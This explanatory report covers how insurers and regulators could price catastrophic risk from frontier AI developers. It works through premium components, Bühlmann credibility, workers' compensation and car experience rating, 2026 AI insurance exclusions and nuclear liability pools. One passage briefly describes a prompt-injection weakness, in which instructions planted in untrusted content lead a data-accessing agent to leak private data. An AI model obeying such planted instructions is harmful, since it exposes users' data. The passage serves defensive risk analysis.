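# Experience-rated and performance-contingent pricing of catastrophic AI risk

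## What it means to price catastrophic AI risk

Experience-rated and performance-contingent pricing are ways to charge a company for risk based on how safely it operates. Under experience rating, an insurer adjusts a policyholder's premium to reflect its past losses, as is common in insurance for workplace injuries and vehicle fleets. A performance-contingent charge is a premium or regulatory fee that rises or falls with measured safety performance against a benchmark, whether or not a loss has occurred. Both methods have entered the debate over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An accident or misuse involving one of these models could cost more than its developer could pay, and there is almost no history of such losses on which to base a price.

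### The parts of a premium

Suppose a frontier AI developer buys a policy against catastrophic harm to other people, with a policy limit (the most the insurer will pay) of $2 billion. Suppose also that each year there is a 1% chance of a loss that uses up the whole limit and a 99% chance of no loss. The expected insured loss is then 0.01 × $2 billion, or $20 million a year. Insurers call the expected insured loss for a period the pure premium. It doesn't include expenses, profit or the cost of capital.

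Any insurer would charge more than the $20 million pure premium, because it must be able to pay $2 billion in a bad year. It therefore holds capital, and its shareholders want a return for putting that capital at risk. How much capital the policy requires depends on what else the insurer covers. If its other risks are unrelated, the same capital can back many policies, because they are unlikely to produce claims in the same year. Suppose this policy ties up $500 million and shareholders want 8% a year more than they would earn on safe bonds. The capital then costs $40 million a year, twice the pure premium. Most of the insurer's profit comes from this charge for capital.

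The 1% is also a guess. An insurer that fears the true figure may be higher will add a charge for uncertainty, here $12 million, which is what it would collect by pricing the risk at 1.6%. Commissions, staff, taxes and claims handling take a further 10% of the final premium. The calculation is:

premium = (pure premium + cost of capital + uncertainty charge) ÷ (1 − expense share)

With the illustrative figures, that is (20 + 40 + 12) ÷ 0.9 = $80 million.

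| Part of the illustrative premium | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pure premium | 1% × $2 billion | $20 million |
| Cost of capital | 8% × $500 million | $40 million |
| Uncertainty charge | 0.6% × $2 billion | $12 million |
| Expenses | 10% of the total | $8 million |
| Total | | $80 million |

If the illustrative developer halves its chance of catastrophe, the pure premium falls to $10 million, but the total premium falls by only about 14%, to about $69 million, unless the insurer also cuts the other charges. The premium can also rise without any change in the developer's risk. If the insurer could not share its capital among unrelated policies and had to hold the full $2 billion for this one, the capital alone would cost $160 million and the premium would be about $213 million.

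### Three ways to set the price

The simplest method multiplies a rate by an exposure base, which is a measure of the developer's size or activity, such as revenue, computing power or hours of agent operation. If the illustrative developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, its $80 million premium is $4 for every $1,000 of revenue. A developer with twice the revenue pays twice as much, and developers with the same revenue pay the same however careful they are.

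Experience rating adjusts a developer's premium using its own loss record. The insurer compares the developer's losses over some years with those of its class, then moves the premium part of the way towards what the record alone would suggest. How far it moves depends on the credibility weight, which is the share of the premium, from 0 to 1, based on the policyholder's own record. This works well for a bakery chain with forty injury claims a year, but an insurer can learn very little from the record of a developer that has never had a $2 billion loss.

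A performance-contingent charge can change without any losses having occurred. The insurer or regulator picks a benchmark, the level of performance at which a developer pays the standard price. The benchmark can be a fixed standard, the developer's own past performance or the average of its peers. Someone then measures the developer's performance, perhaps by testing its models for dangerous behaviour or auditing its security. With a standard price of $80 million, the illustrative developer might pay $72 million for beating the benchmark by an agreed margin and $96 million for missing it, even in a year without losses. The price reflects catastrophic risk only to the extent that these measurements predict the chance of a catastrophe.

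A regulator can use the same formulas without selling insurance. It could charge the illustrative developer a fee of $20 million a year, the probability times the loss, and raise or lower that fee with performance. Because the regulator doesn't promise to pay claims, it needs no capital to back them and can leave out the $40 million return on capital. Its fee also isn't limited by a policy's maximum payout. A 1% chance of $50 billion in harm would support a fee of $500 million, whereas an insurer with a $2 billion limit would still count an expected loss of $20 million. The developer gets no cover for the fee and remains liable for any harm it causes.

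### Liability, insurance and the incentive to take care

Liability insurance pays what a policyholder legally owes to others, so its value depends on the law. A developer that expects courts to excuse it has little reason to buy coverage. For decades, Section 230, a 1996 provision, has largely shielded American web companies from claims over what their users post. Moody's Analytics thinks this shield may protect AI companies less well because they materially contribute to the content, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Contracts can also limit liability. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in its 2026 paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the previous twelve months' fees. That cap doesn't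 limit claims from people who have signed no contract. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, an essay with Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, doubts that lawsuits will be effective, since courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert inquiry into what went wrong. Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the case for insurance.

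A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes, so liability does not deter it from causing harm beyond what it can pay for. If the illustrative developer could pay at most $10 billion and caused $50 billion of harm, the victims would bear the other $40 billion. An article in Lawfare lists this as one of three reasons why frontier developers spend too little on safety, and proposes making them jointly liable for what any one of them cannot pay. The largest developers can pay a great deal, so the problem arises mainly with the largest losses, which are the ones this kind of pricing is meant to address.

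Moral hazard is the fall in a party's incentive to take care when someone else bears its losses. Suppose a safety measure costs the illustrative developer $6 million a year and halves its 1% chance of a $2 billion loss. The measure cuts expected losses by $10 million, so it is worth buying without insurance, but it saves the developer nothing under full cover at a flat premium. If the insurer lowers the premium by more than $6 million when the measure is in place, the developer has a reason to buy it again. Restoring this incentive is the main argument for tying price to performance.

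Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier parties to buy more cover at a given price, because they know their own risk better than the insurer does. Suppose two developers look alike to an insurer, but one has a 0.5% annual chance of a $2 billion loss and the other has a 1.5% chance. If the insurer charges both the average pure premium of $20 million, the safer developer pays twice its expected loss. If that developer declines the cover, the insurer collects $20 million against an expected loss of $30 million. *investigating an insurance for ai startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives related reasons to avoid frontier developers as customers: they are big enough to need little outside insurance, and they know much more than the insurer does.

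All of this applies to losses that somebody could pay. A two-billion-dollar loss is catastrophic by most standards, but insurers pay more than that after a bad hurricane. An uninsurable loss is one too large or too uncertain for any private insurer to promise to pay. Human extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave neither claimant nor insurer. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* draws a similar distinction between harm on a civilizational scale, which would make insurance largely irrelevant, and harms that could be severe but still insurable, such as an agent executing unauthorized transactions or a cyberattack spreading through a shared vendor. Whether a loss is insurable depends on the market as well as the harm. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) says traditional insurance can't cover frontier AI's extreme risks,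 but argues that catastrophe bonds, which pass a disaster's cost to investors, could cover some of them.

### What a developer can buy in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its registration statement for a stock-market listing on October 26, 2026. The company wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could cause harm that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, has the capacity or expertise to cover. National Law Review reports that it also called the market for AI-specific cover "nascent and evolving" and said it might fail to get some cover on reasonable terms or at all. Part of this is routine, because companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on listings cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Anthropic has already had a loss that its policies did not fully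 cover, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

The obstacle seems to be the supply of cover, not buyers' ability to pay for it. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, and the illustrative $80 million premium would be about 0.5% of that. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He gains from talk of a shortage, but the limits that insurers publish support his claim.

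A spokesman for Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, told the same newspaper that it offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million. Forty such policies would add up to the illustrative $2 billion. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions from public materials, and lists a $50 million product from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and a $25 million one from Armilla. Most of the specialist products it describes cover false outputs, copyright claims, failures by AI agents or models that become less accurate over time. They are useful to a business that relies on a chatbot but poorly suited to a developer worried about a disaster.

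The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. This is the largest reported cover for a frontier developer, but it is less than a sixth of the illustrative policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarizes that report, adds that OpenAI was considering insuring itself with roughly $60 billion in investor funds. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly looked at captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. CSIS describes a captive as a partition of the balance sheet. That seems right for a pure captive, which insures only its owner, because the owner still pays for the loss unless the captive buys reinsurance.

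Insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published a set of generative-AI exclusions in July 2025. One of them, form CG 40 47, excludes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 4,078 state-level exclusion records up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. Bloomberg Law gives 2,369 as the number filed, which is too low if Rosanes is right. The count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, and an insurer that files one form in forty states presumably appears in it forty times.

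An insurer can also file an exclusion without using it. AIG has told regulators it may want the wording but has said it has no current plan to use it. Still, insurers are fairly clearly moving toward excluding AI damage. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so. Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, is considering a further exclusion for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has written to insurers calling such exclusions a "backward step" and will advise clients to seek cover elsewhere.

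RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) examines these exclusions alongside AI incidents, lawsuits and state laws. It finds a mismatch between businesses' fast adoption of AI and the fragmented market for insuring the losses. Misinformation dominates the recorded incidents, and intellectual property dominates the lawsuits. The report also identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across several kinds of insurance at once. Its evidence is of limited use for frontier developers. The filings it covers come from the admitted market, where state-licensed insurers file their forms with regulators, but large and unusual risks often go to specialist insurers outside that market. A record made up mostly of false statements and copyright claims also gives an underwriter almost no basis for assessing a 1% chance of losing $2 billion.

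No public source up to late October 2026 shows an insurer selling experience-rated catastrophe cover to a frontier developer, though private contracts may contain unpublished terms. The reports on OpenAI's $300 million of cover give the amount and the broker, but not how the insurers set the price. A mutual for frontier developers, an insurer owned by its policyholders, is still only a proposal in Dattani's essay. The closest existing practice to a performance-contingent premium is in small specialist policies, which insurers often underwrite by running simulations to see how often a model makes mistakes. Those simulations test for common errors, which an insurer can count.

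### Why cover is scarce

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published a set of criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. CSIS lists nine. Five are actuarial: losses should occur at random, the maximum possible loss should be bearable, the average loss should be predictable, losses should be frequent enough to study, and the policyholder should not know much more than the insurer. Two concern the market: premiums must be adequate and affordable, and the limits on cover must be acceptable to both sides. The last two require that the insurance be legal and consistent with public policy. Berliner's list gives no formula for weighing one unmet criterion against another.

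The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied the nine criteria to generative AI in October 2025, drawing on a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. It judged that generative AI violates three of the criteria, strains five and satisfies one. CSIS, which reproduces the assessment, lists maximum possible loss and information asymmetry among the three violated criteria, but gives the third as average loss in one place and loss frequency in another. The discrepancy hardly matters for a catastrophe policy, which fails both criteria.

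The difficulty of estimating average loss is the easier one to document. CSIS compares an award of 812 Canadian dollars over an Air Canada chatbot's false statement with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, a range of six orders of magnitude. Averaging those two figures would not help an underwriter predict the next claim. For the illustrative developer, this difficulty is reflected in the uncertainty charge, which the insurer adds because it lacks a claims history.

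Maximum loss is harder to deal with because it also depends on whether losses are independent, which Leung and colleagues treat as a separate criterion. Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen at different times to different people. A few developers supply the models that thousands of businesses run, so one defect could produce claims from all of those businesses together. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford one provider's mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung and colleagues score this concentration as a failure on independence, bounded loss and economic feasibility, and they found no public product that covers losses correlated across policyholders. An insurer that covers both a developer and its customers cannot count on the claims arriving in different years, so in the illustrative premium it would have to set aside the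 full $2 billion rather than $500 million.

Randomness is less clear-cut, because a developer chooses what to release and when, and some weaknesses follow from design. Leung and colleagues give the example of an agent that can access private data, read untrusted content and send messages out. Anyone who can plant instructions in that content may be able to steal the data. They argue that the first response to such a weakness is to change the configuration, and that insurance comes second. A price that depended on the configuration would also encourage that change, though they found no public product that appears to price configuration directly.

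CSIS regards information asymmetry as the most fundamental failure and expects the others to become easier to repair once insurers can verify what their policyholders do. Insurers' own accounts support its view of information asymmetry. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and reported that their answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data in most cases". Verification could plausibly make the other failures easier to repair for ordinary business uses of AI, but this seems too hopeful for catastrophes. An insurer that knew the illustrative developer's risk to be exactly 1% could drop the $12 million uncertainty charge, and the premium would fall from $80 million to about $67 million. The insurer would still have to find $2 billion in the bad year and pay shareholders to stand ready to cover that loss.

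## How past losses change a premium, and why catastrophes leave too few

Insurers usually learn how risky a policyholder is from its losses, and actuaries have a standard rule for turning those losses into a price. The same rule shows how little an insurer can learn about catastrophic risk from a developer's record.

### How much weight a record deserves

Suppose the drivers in some class have 0.2 accidents a year on average, and one of them has averaged 0.6. That driver may be worse than the others or may have been unlucky. The Society of Actuaries, which uses this example in a study note, puts the best forecast somewhere between the two figures. An experience-rated premium is a weighted average of the same kind:

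premium = Z × own average + (1 − Z) × class average

Z is the credibility weight. At Z = 0.5, the insurer would expect 0.4 accidents a year from this driver.

In 1967 the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann worked out which Z gives the most accurate forecast. A firm's own average is unreliable because its losses vary by chance from year to year. Call the variance of one year's losses s² (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Averaging over n years reduces it to s²/n. The class average has much less of this noise, but it's the wrong figure for any firm that differs from its class. Call the variance of true risk between firms v. The expected squared error of the mixed forecast is then:

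Z² × s²/n + (1 − Z)² × v

The Z that makes this error smallest is:

Z = v ÷ (v + s²/n) = n ÷ (n + k), where k = s² ÷ v

k is the average random variance within a firm divided by the variance of true risk between firms. It is also the number of years a firm needs before its own record counts for half of its premium. The steadier the losses and the more firms differ in true risk, the smaller k is and the sooner a firm's own record outweighs the class average.

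Actuaries often model loss counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events occurring at a constant average rate and has a variance equal to its mean. They often model the spread of true rates among firms with a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values. With this pair, Bühlmann's rule gives exactly the same answer as a full Bayesian calculation, according to Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Chapter 12 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*.

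In an illustrative class, firms average 2 ordinary claims a year, with a standard deviation of 1 between firms. The variance is 2 within a firm and 1 between firms, so k = 2. Three years of records give Z = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. A firm with three claims in those years has averaged 1 a year, so its forecast is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, which is 30% below the class average. A firm with no claims in those years would get 60% off.

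To find k in practice, an insurer needs many policyholders, some of them with claims. Open Actuarial Textbooks gives an exercise with 2,000 policies over five years, of which 923 had no claims and 25 had five. The average is 0.86 claims per policy. If every policyholder carried the same risk, the variance would also be about 0.86. The actual variance is about 1.14, and the extra 0.28 measures how much the policyholders' underlying risks differ. This gives a Z of about 0.24 for a five-year record. A policyholder with three claims would pay for about 1.4 claims over the next five years, compared with 0.86 for the average policyholder.

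### Injuries at work and car accidents

Workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work, is the best-known American use of experience rating. In most states, the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) compares each employer's losses with those of its class and produces a multiplier called the experience modification. An employer with a multiplier of 1.25 pays 25% more than the standard premium.

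NCCI's 2021 guide *ABCs of Experience Rating* gives the example of an employer with expected losses of $176,190 over three years, based on its payroll and the average losses for its kinds of work. NCCI counts the first $18,000 of each claim as a primary loss and the rest as an excess loss. The formula includes primary losses in full but only a fraction of excess losses, which depends on the employer's size and is 14% here. NCCI then adds the same stabilizing value to both actual and expected losses, which limits how far one claim can move the result.

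| NCCI's example | Actual | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Primary losses | $68,584 | $56,172 |
| 14% of excess losses | $4,478 | $16,803 |
| Stabilizing value | $150,615 | $150,615 |
| Total | $223,677 | $223,590 |

The modification is 223,677 ÷ 223,590, or 1.00. This employer's primary losses were higher than expected and its excess losses were lower, and the two differences nearly cancel out.

The stabilizing value is the 86% of expected excess losses that the formula leaves out elsewhere, plus an amount called ballast, here $47,400. Ballast plays roughly the same role as k in Bühlmann's rule. The credibility weight on this employer's primary losses is expected losses divided by the sum of expected losses and ballast, or 176,190 ÷ 223,590 = 0.79. The weight on its excess losses is 14% of that, or 0.11.

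The employer's modification would have been 0.67 with no claims. Ten extra claims of $5,000 each would have raised it from 1.00 to 1.22, but one extra claim of $50,000 would have raised it only to 1.10. NCCI gives more weight to the number of accidents than to their cost because cost depends more on luck. The death of a young worker with a spouse and three children costs an insurer far more than the death of an older worker with no dependents, even if the accidents were the same.

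NCCI also caps each claim, at $250,000 in its example, so claims of $500,000 and $5 million would both have raised the modification to 1.23. NCCI considers very large losses so rare that counting them in full makes its predictions worse. NCCI has since revised the details. Split points began to differ between states in 2024 (Karas and Bizer, 2024, *NCCI Changes to 2024 Experience Mod Rating Data*). SAIF's *NCCI plan performance improvement strategy* describes NCCI's new aim of setting the cap at the 95th percentile of claims that involve lost working time. The basic calculation is the same in the edition of the manual effective July 2025 (O'Brien, Mattei and colleagues, 2024, *NCCI's Experience Rating Plan Manual for Workers Compensation and Employers Liability Insurance*).

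Washington, which runs its own scheme, also gives less weight to the excess part of a claim. Rules from the Washington State Legislature attribute this to actuarial studies that found the excess part a poorer guide to future losses. One of the legislature's tables gives employers with expected losses of up to $6,000 a credibility weight of 12% on primary losses and 7% on excess losses. Almost all the losses under a catastrophe policy would be the large, rare kind to which both schemes give less weight.

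Car insurers in many countries use bonus-malus systems, which typically ignore the size of claims. In Luxembourg, a new driver starts at degree 11 and pays the full basic premium. Each clean year lowers the degree by one and each at-fault claim raises it by three, within a range from −3 to 22, according to Baloise, an insurer there. A driver at −3 pays 45% of the basic premium, and four consecutive clean years bring even a driver at degree 22 back to 11, as LALUX explains in *I’ve just bought my first car and want to insure it*. Someone with one at-fault claim every four years stays at roughly the same degree. France uses a coefficient that starts at 1 and falls by 5% with each accident-free year, according to Service-Public's *Bonus-malus in automobile insurance*.

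These scales work because ordinary drivers have enough accidents to reveal the differences between them. Various studies have found that the claims a driver has caused predict future claims better than age, gender or vehicle use, according to *Chapter 12 Bonus-Malus*, from an online textbook on insurance mathematics. But if only the number of claims matters, a driver may save money by paying for a small dent and not reporting it. Lemaire, in *La soif du bonus*, called this the "hunger for bonus" and calculated when Belgian drivers should pay for damage themselves. In most states, NCCI counts only 30% of any claim that involves medical costs alone, partly to give employers less reason to hide such claims. A developer whose premium rose with each reported incident would also be tempted to hide incidents, which complicates any plan to use near misses as extra data.

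### The same rule with a 1% risk

Suppose the illustrative developer's class averages 0.01 catastrophes a year, each of which uses up the $2 billion policy limit. Suppose also that the standard deviation between developers is 0.01, which is large relative to the average. The random variance within a developer is 0.01 and the variance between developers is 0.0001, so k in Bühlmann's rule is 100. Three years of records give Z = 3 ÷ 103, or about 0.03. The developer would need 100 years of records before its own experience counted for half of its premium.

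Three clean years would cut its pure premium from $20 million to $19.4 million. If the insurer left its charges for capital and uncertainty unchanged, the full $80 million premium would fall by about $650,000, or less than 1%. That is slightly more than the cut in the pure premium because expenses, which are 10% of the full premium, would fall too. The French car scale would give a discount of about 14% for the same three years.

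One catastrophe in those three years would put the developer's own average loss at $667 million a year, a third of $2 billion. The pure premium would then be 0.03 × $667 million + 0.97 × $20 million, or $38.8 million with the unrounded weight. That is almost double the class price, but the developer would start paying it only after the catastrophe, and might have failed by then.

Such a small adjustment does little to encourage care. The $6 million safety measure in the earlier illustration halved the developer's 1% risk. Under this rule, it would save the developer about $0.3 million a year in expected surcharges (the chance of paying $19.4 million more in each of three years would be 0.5 percentage points lower). In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, lists individually priced premiums among insurers' tools against moral hazard and argues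 that insurance can be especially effective at reducing harm from catastrophic accidents. Even if he is right, insurers can't use the loss record to set individual prices for those accidents.

The result also depends on how much developers differ, which nobody knows. In the table, the illustrative class average stays at 1% and only the spread changes.

| Standard deviation between developers | k | Z after three years | Pure premium after three clean years | Pure premium after one catastrophe in three years |
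|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | 2,500 | 0.001 | $20.0 million | $20.8 million |
| 1 percentage point | 100 | 0.03 | $19.4 million | $38.8 million |
| 3 percentage points | 11 | 0.21 | $15.7 million | $157 million |

An insurer should react strongly to one catastrophe if it thinks a few developers are very dangerous and the rest nearly safe, but hardly at all if it thinks they are all much alike. It can't tell from the claims data which view is right. Open Actuarial Textbooks warns that in noisy data the estimated variance between firms can be negative, which is impossible for a real variance. If every developer has a clean record, the estimated variances within and between firms are both zero, so k, their ratio, is zero divided by zero.

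The class average is a bigger problem, and it determines 97% of the price when Z is 0.03. Bakeries' average is based on thousands of claims, but the 1% used for frontier developers in this illustration would be somebody's opinion. Ordinary AI cover has a milder version of this problem. AI liability claims are still sparse, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, and many technology companies still pay a premium based on revenue, headcount, industry and prior claims, with no assessment of how their models behave. A June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted in the article, warns that "insurers end up pricing uncertainty rather than risk" if a model can't be tested.

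### What a clean record can prove

A record without catastrophes still rules out very high risks. Suppose each developer has the same chance p of a catastrophe each year and the years are independent. The chance of seeing none in n developer-years (one developer operating for one year) is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n. Any higher risk would have produced at least one catastrophe more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without a death.

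Fifty developer-years without a catastrophe would therefore be compatible with a risk of up to about 6% a year. Lowering that bound to 1% would require about 300 such developer-years, or six developers operating for half a century. These figures use a one-sided bound. A statistics note from the University of York uses a two-sided interval, with 2.5% in place of 5%, which raises the bound after fifty developer-years to about 7%.

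The bound is a poor basis for a price. At 6%, the illustrative policy would have a pure premium of $120 million, six times the figure at 1%, and fifty clean years are no evidence that the higher figure is right. Adding several bounds together exaggerates the risk further, a danger that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies in medical decisions. If a regulator assigned a 6% bound to each of five kinds of AI catastrophe, the total would be 30%, although the same fifty years of data give a bound of only 6% on the chance of any catastrophe.

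Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for using all prior knowledge and reporting the whole range of uncertainty. In one example, a new dye for medical scans had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But the older dye had caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and an estimate that started from that figure put the new dye's risk at 0.022%, with a 95% bound of 0.11%. They also tried several starting assumptions that statisticians use to represent ignorance, but these gave 95% bounds from almost zero to 1.8%, so none was really neutral.

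Their advice suits medical dyes better than frontier AI, because the older dye had a long record. Suppose two insurers use the same fifty clean developer-years to estimate one shared rate. The first starts from an average of 1% with a standard deviation of 1%, and ends at 0.67%. The second starts from 5% with a standard deviation of 5%, and ends at 1.4%. Their pure premiums for the illustrative policy would be about $13 million and $29 million. The fifty years would have narrowed the gap, but the second insurer would still charge more than twice as much as the first.

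A clean record is even less useful for telling one developer from another. A developer with a 1% annual risk has a 90.4% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years, and a developer with a 0.5% risk has a 95.1% chance. An insurer that initially thought it equally likely to be covering either one would, after ten clean years, put the probability that it had the safer one at 51%. It would need more than 580 clean years to reach 95%. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but would still leave a one-in-three chance that the developer was the safer one. On Luxembourg's car scale, the riskier developer would have an 87% chance of reaching the largest discount in fourteen years without a setback, compared with 93% for the safer one.

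### Problems that more years would not cure

All of these calculations assume that a firm's risk stays the same while the insurer observes it. Open Actuarial Textbooks states this as a condition of Bühlmann's rule, but actuaries can relax the assumption. *The Credibility of the Overall Rate Indication*, an article published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, models expected costs that drift at random from year to year. In such a model, the likely gap between a firm's past and current risk grows each year, so old records become less useful as new ones come in.

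Frontier developers replace their models far faster than a loss record could build up. NCCI's formula uses policies that began between 21 and 57 months before the new rate takes effect, because insurers need time to value and report claims. On the same timetable, a developer whose policies renew each January would pay a 2027 premium based on its policies for 2023, 2024 and 2025. That record would include no losses from models released in 2026 or planned for 2027. A new developer would have no record, and under NCCI's rules a new business pays the standard price.

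When a developer is growing, its loss record provides less evidence than the number of years suggests. Insurers allow for changes in size by counting units of exposure instead of years, so a fleet of 15 vehicles provides more evidence in a year than a fleet of 9. Suppose the illustrative developer's exposure base is hours of agent operation, and the hours double every year. Three years of use at 1, 2 and 4 units total 7 units, which is less than the 8 units in the year the insurer is about to cover. If the risk in the coming year is 1%, Z falls from 0.03 to 0.009, and the discount for a clean record falls from $0.6 million to less than $0.2 million.

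Adding up the records of several developers helps only if their losses are independent. Developers may use similar training methods, run similar safety tests and depend on the same suppliers, so one flaw could affect several of them in the same year. Suppose fifty developer-years came from five developers over ten years, and in any year either all five would have a catastrophe or none would. The insurer would have only ten independent observations, and the 95% bound would rise from 6% to about 26%. After a catastrophe at one developer, an insurer would have good reason to raise the class average, because the loss would be evidence about the methods they all use. Most of the increase in a careful developer's premium could then come from a competitor's accident.

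Variation in the size of losses also increases k. The illustrative policy assumes that every catastrophe costs the insurer exactly $2 billion. If sizes vary in the same way at every firm, k has to be multiplied by the average squared loss divided by the square of the average loss. This factor is 2 for an exponential distribution, where moderate losses are common and very large ones quickly become rare. It can be far larger for a heavy-tailed distribution, where a few enormous losses account for much of the total. An exercise in Open Actuarial Textbooks uses a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 2. This distribution has a finite average but infinite variance, which makes k infinite and Z zero however long the record is.

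The average of past losses is also unreliable when the tail is heavy. Suppose 99 in every 100 AI catastrophes cost $2 billion and the other one costs $1 trillion. The true average is about $12 billion, but a sample of fifty catastrophes has a 61% chance of including only the smaller kind, which would put the average at $2 billion. An insurer with a $2 billion policy limit is protected from this error because it never pays more than that. A regulator that based a fee on total harm would not be protected, and could easily set the fee at a sixth of what it should be.

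Some losses also come to light long after the conduct that caused them. Asbestos is the standard case, since many workers fell ill decades after breathing the dust. An AI developer could have losses of this kind if someone stole a model and used it years later, or if software written by AI contained a flaw that went unnoticed until an attacker found it. During the delay, the developer's record looks clean and its premium falls. Suppose a catastrophe takes twenty years on average to surface, with the same chance of discovery in each year. The insurer would then learn only as much from three years without a claim as it would from about eleven weeks without one if catastrophes surfaced immediately. That would justify a discount of about $43,000 on the illustrative developer's $20 million pure premium.

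By the time such a claim arrives, the people who took the risk may have left and the developer may have changed hands. NCCI generally transfers an employer's record to the new owner, so the surcharge for a bad history stays with the business after a sale. But it can't make the people who caused the loss pay more at the time they were deciding how careful to be.

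## How insurers have priced other rare disasters

Insurers have covered some rare disasters for decades without the claims record that Bühlmann's rule needs, relying instead on inspections, judgment and low policy limits. Liability insurance for American nuclear power plants is one of the oldest examples, and supporters of insurance for frontier AI often take it as their starting point.

### Pricing a nuclear plant

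American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is a pool of insurance companies that covers what nuclear plants owe the public after an accident. It had 23 members in 2019. Each promises to pay a fixed share of any loss, and none has to pay another's share. The law, as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires operators of large reactors to carry the maximum private insurance "available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms". That maximum has been $500 million since January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society.

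After more than sixty years, ANI still has too few claims to calculate prices from. It sets its rates mainly by underwriters' judgment, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The underwriters consider a reactor's type, use, power, location, containment and operating history. Power and location usually affect the premium most. In 2019, when the maximum cover was $450 million, a site with one reactor paid an average of $987,000 for it. A site with three reactors paid an average of $1.9 million, only about twice as much, because all three shared one policy limit.

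Operating history is the part of the price that works like a performance-contingent charge. ANI compares each reactor's environmental releases, regulatory performance and abnormal occurrences with those of all the reactors it insures, then adds a charge or gives a credit. A plant can therefore pay more without having had a claim.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sends its own engineers to inspect the plants, both to reduce the insurers' risk and to collect information for underwriting and rating, according to its *Engineering for Safety*. Trout, citing J. E. Gudgel's dissertation *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), writes that ANI uses these inspections to determine an Engineering Rating Factor for each site, which can add a surcharge to the base premium. Trout reports that the factor correlates with NRC reports and with a safety index that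 the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), usually keeps private, but doesn't give the strength of either correlation.

The correlations suggest that ANI doesn't set surcharges arbitrarily, but the three assessments aren't fully independent. ANI considers regulatory performance when it rates a reactor, and its engineers stay in contact with both the NRC and INPO. Even perfect agreement among the assessments wouldn't show that plants with a high factor are more likely to have a catastrophe, and American reactors have had too few serious accidents to test whether they are.

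### Refunds and retrospective premiums

Nuclear operators may later get back some of their premium or have to pay more. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) pays the refunds through its Industry Credit Rating Plan. It puts about 75% of each premium into a fund reserved for claims and the cost of handling them, and ten years later it returns part of the money based on industry-wide claims. Arceneaux and colleagues report that policyholders got back about 92% of what they had paid into the fund in 2008, but less than 22% for 1989. For all premiums from 1957 to 2008, the figure was 62%. The insurers keep the investment income, which makes up about half of what they earn from nuclear risks.

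This is experience rating for the industry as a whole, because a plant's refund doesn't depend on its own claims. The refund may also weaken the surcharge for poor performance, if ANI puts surcharges into the fund with the rest of the premium. In that case, at the 2008 refund rate, about $140,000 of a hypothetical $200,000 surcharge would be refunded ten years later, leaving a penalty of about $60,000 plus the lost interest.

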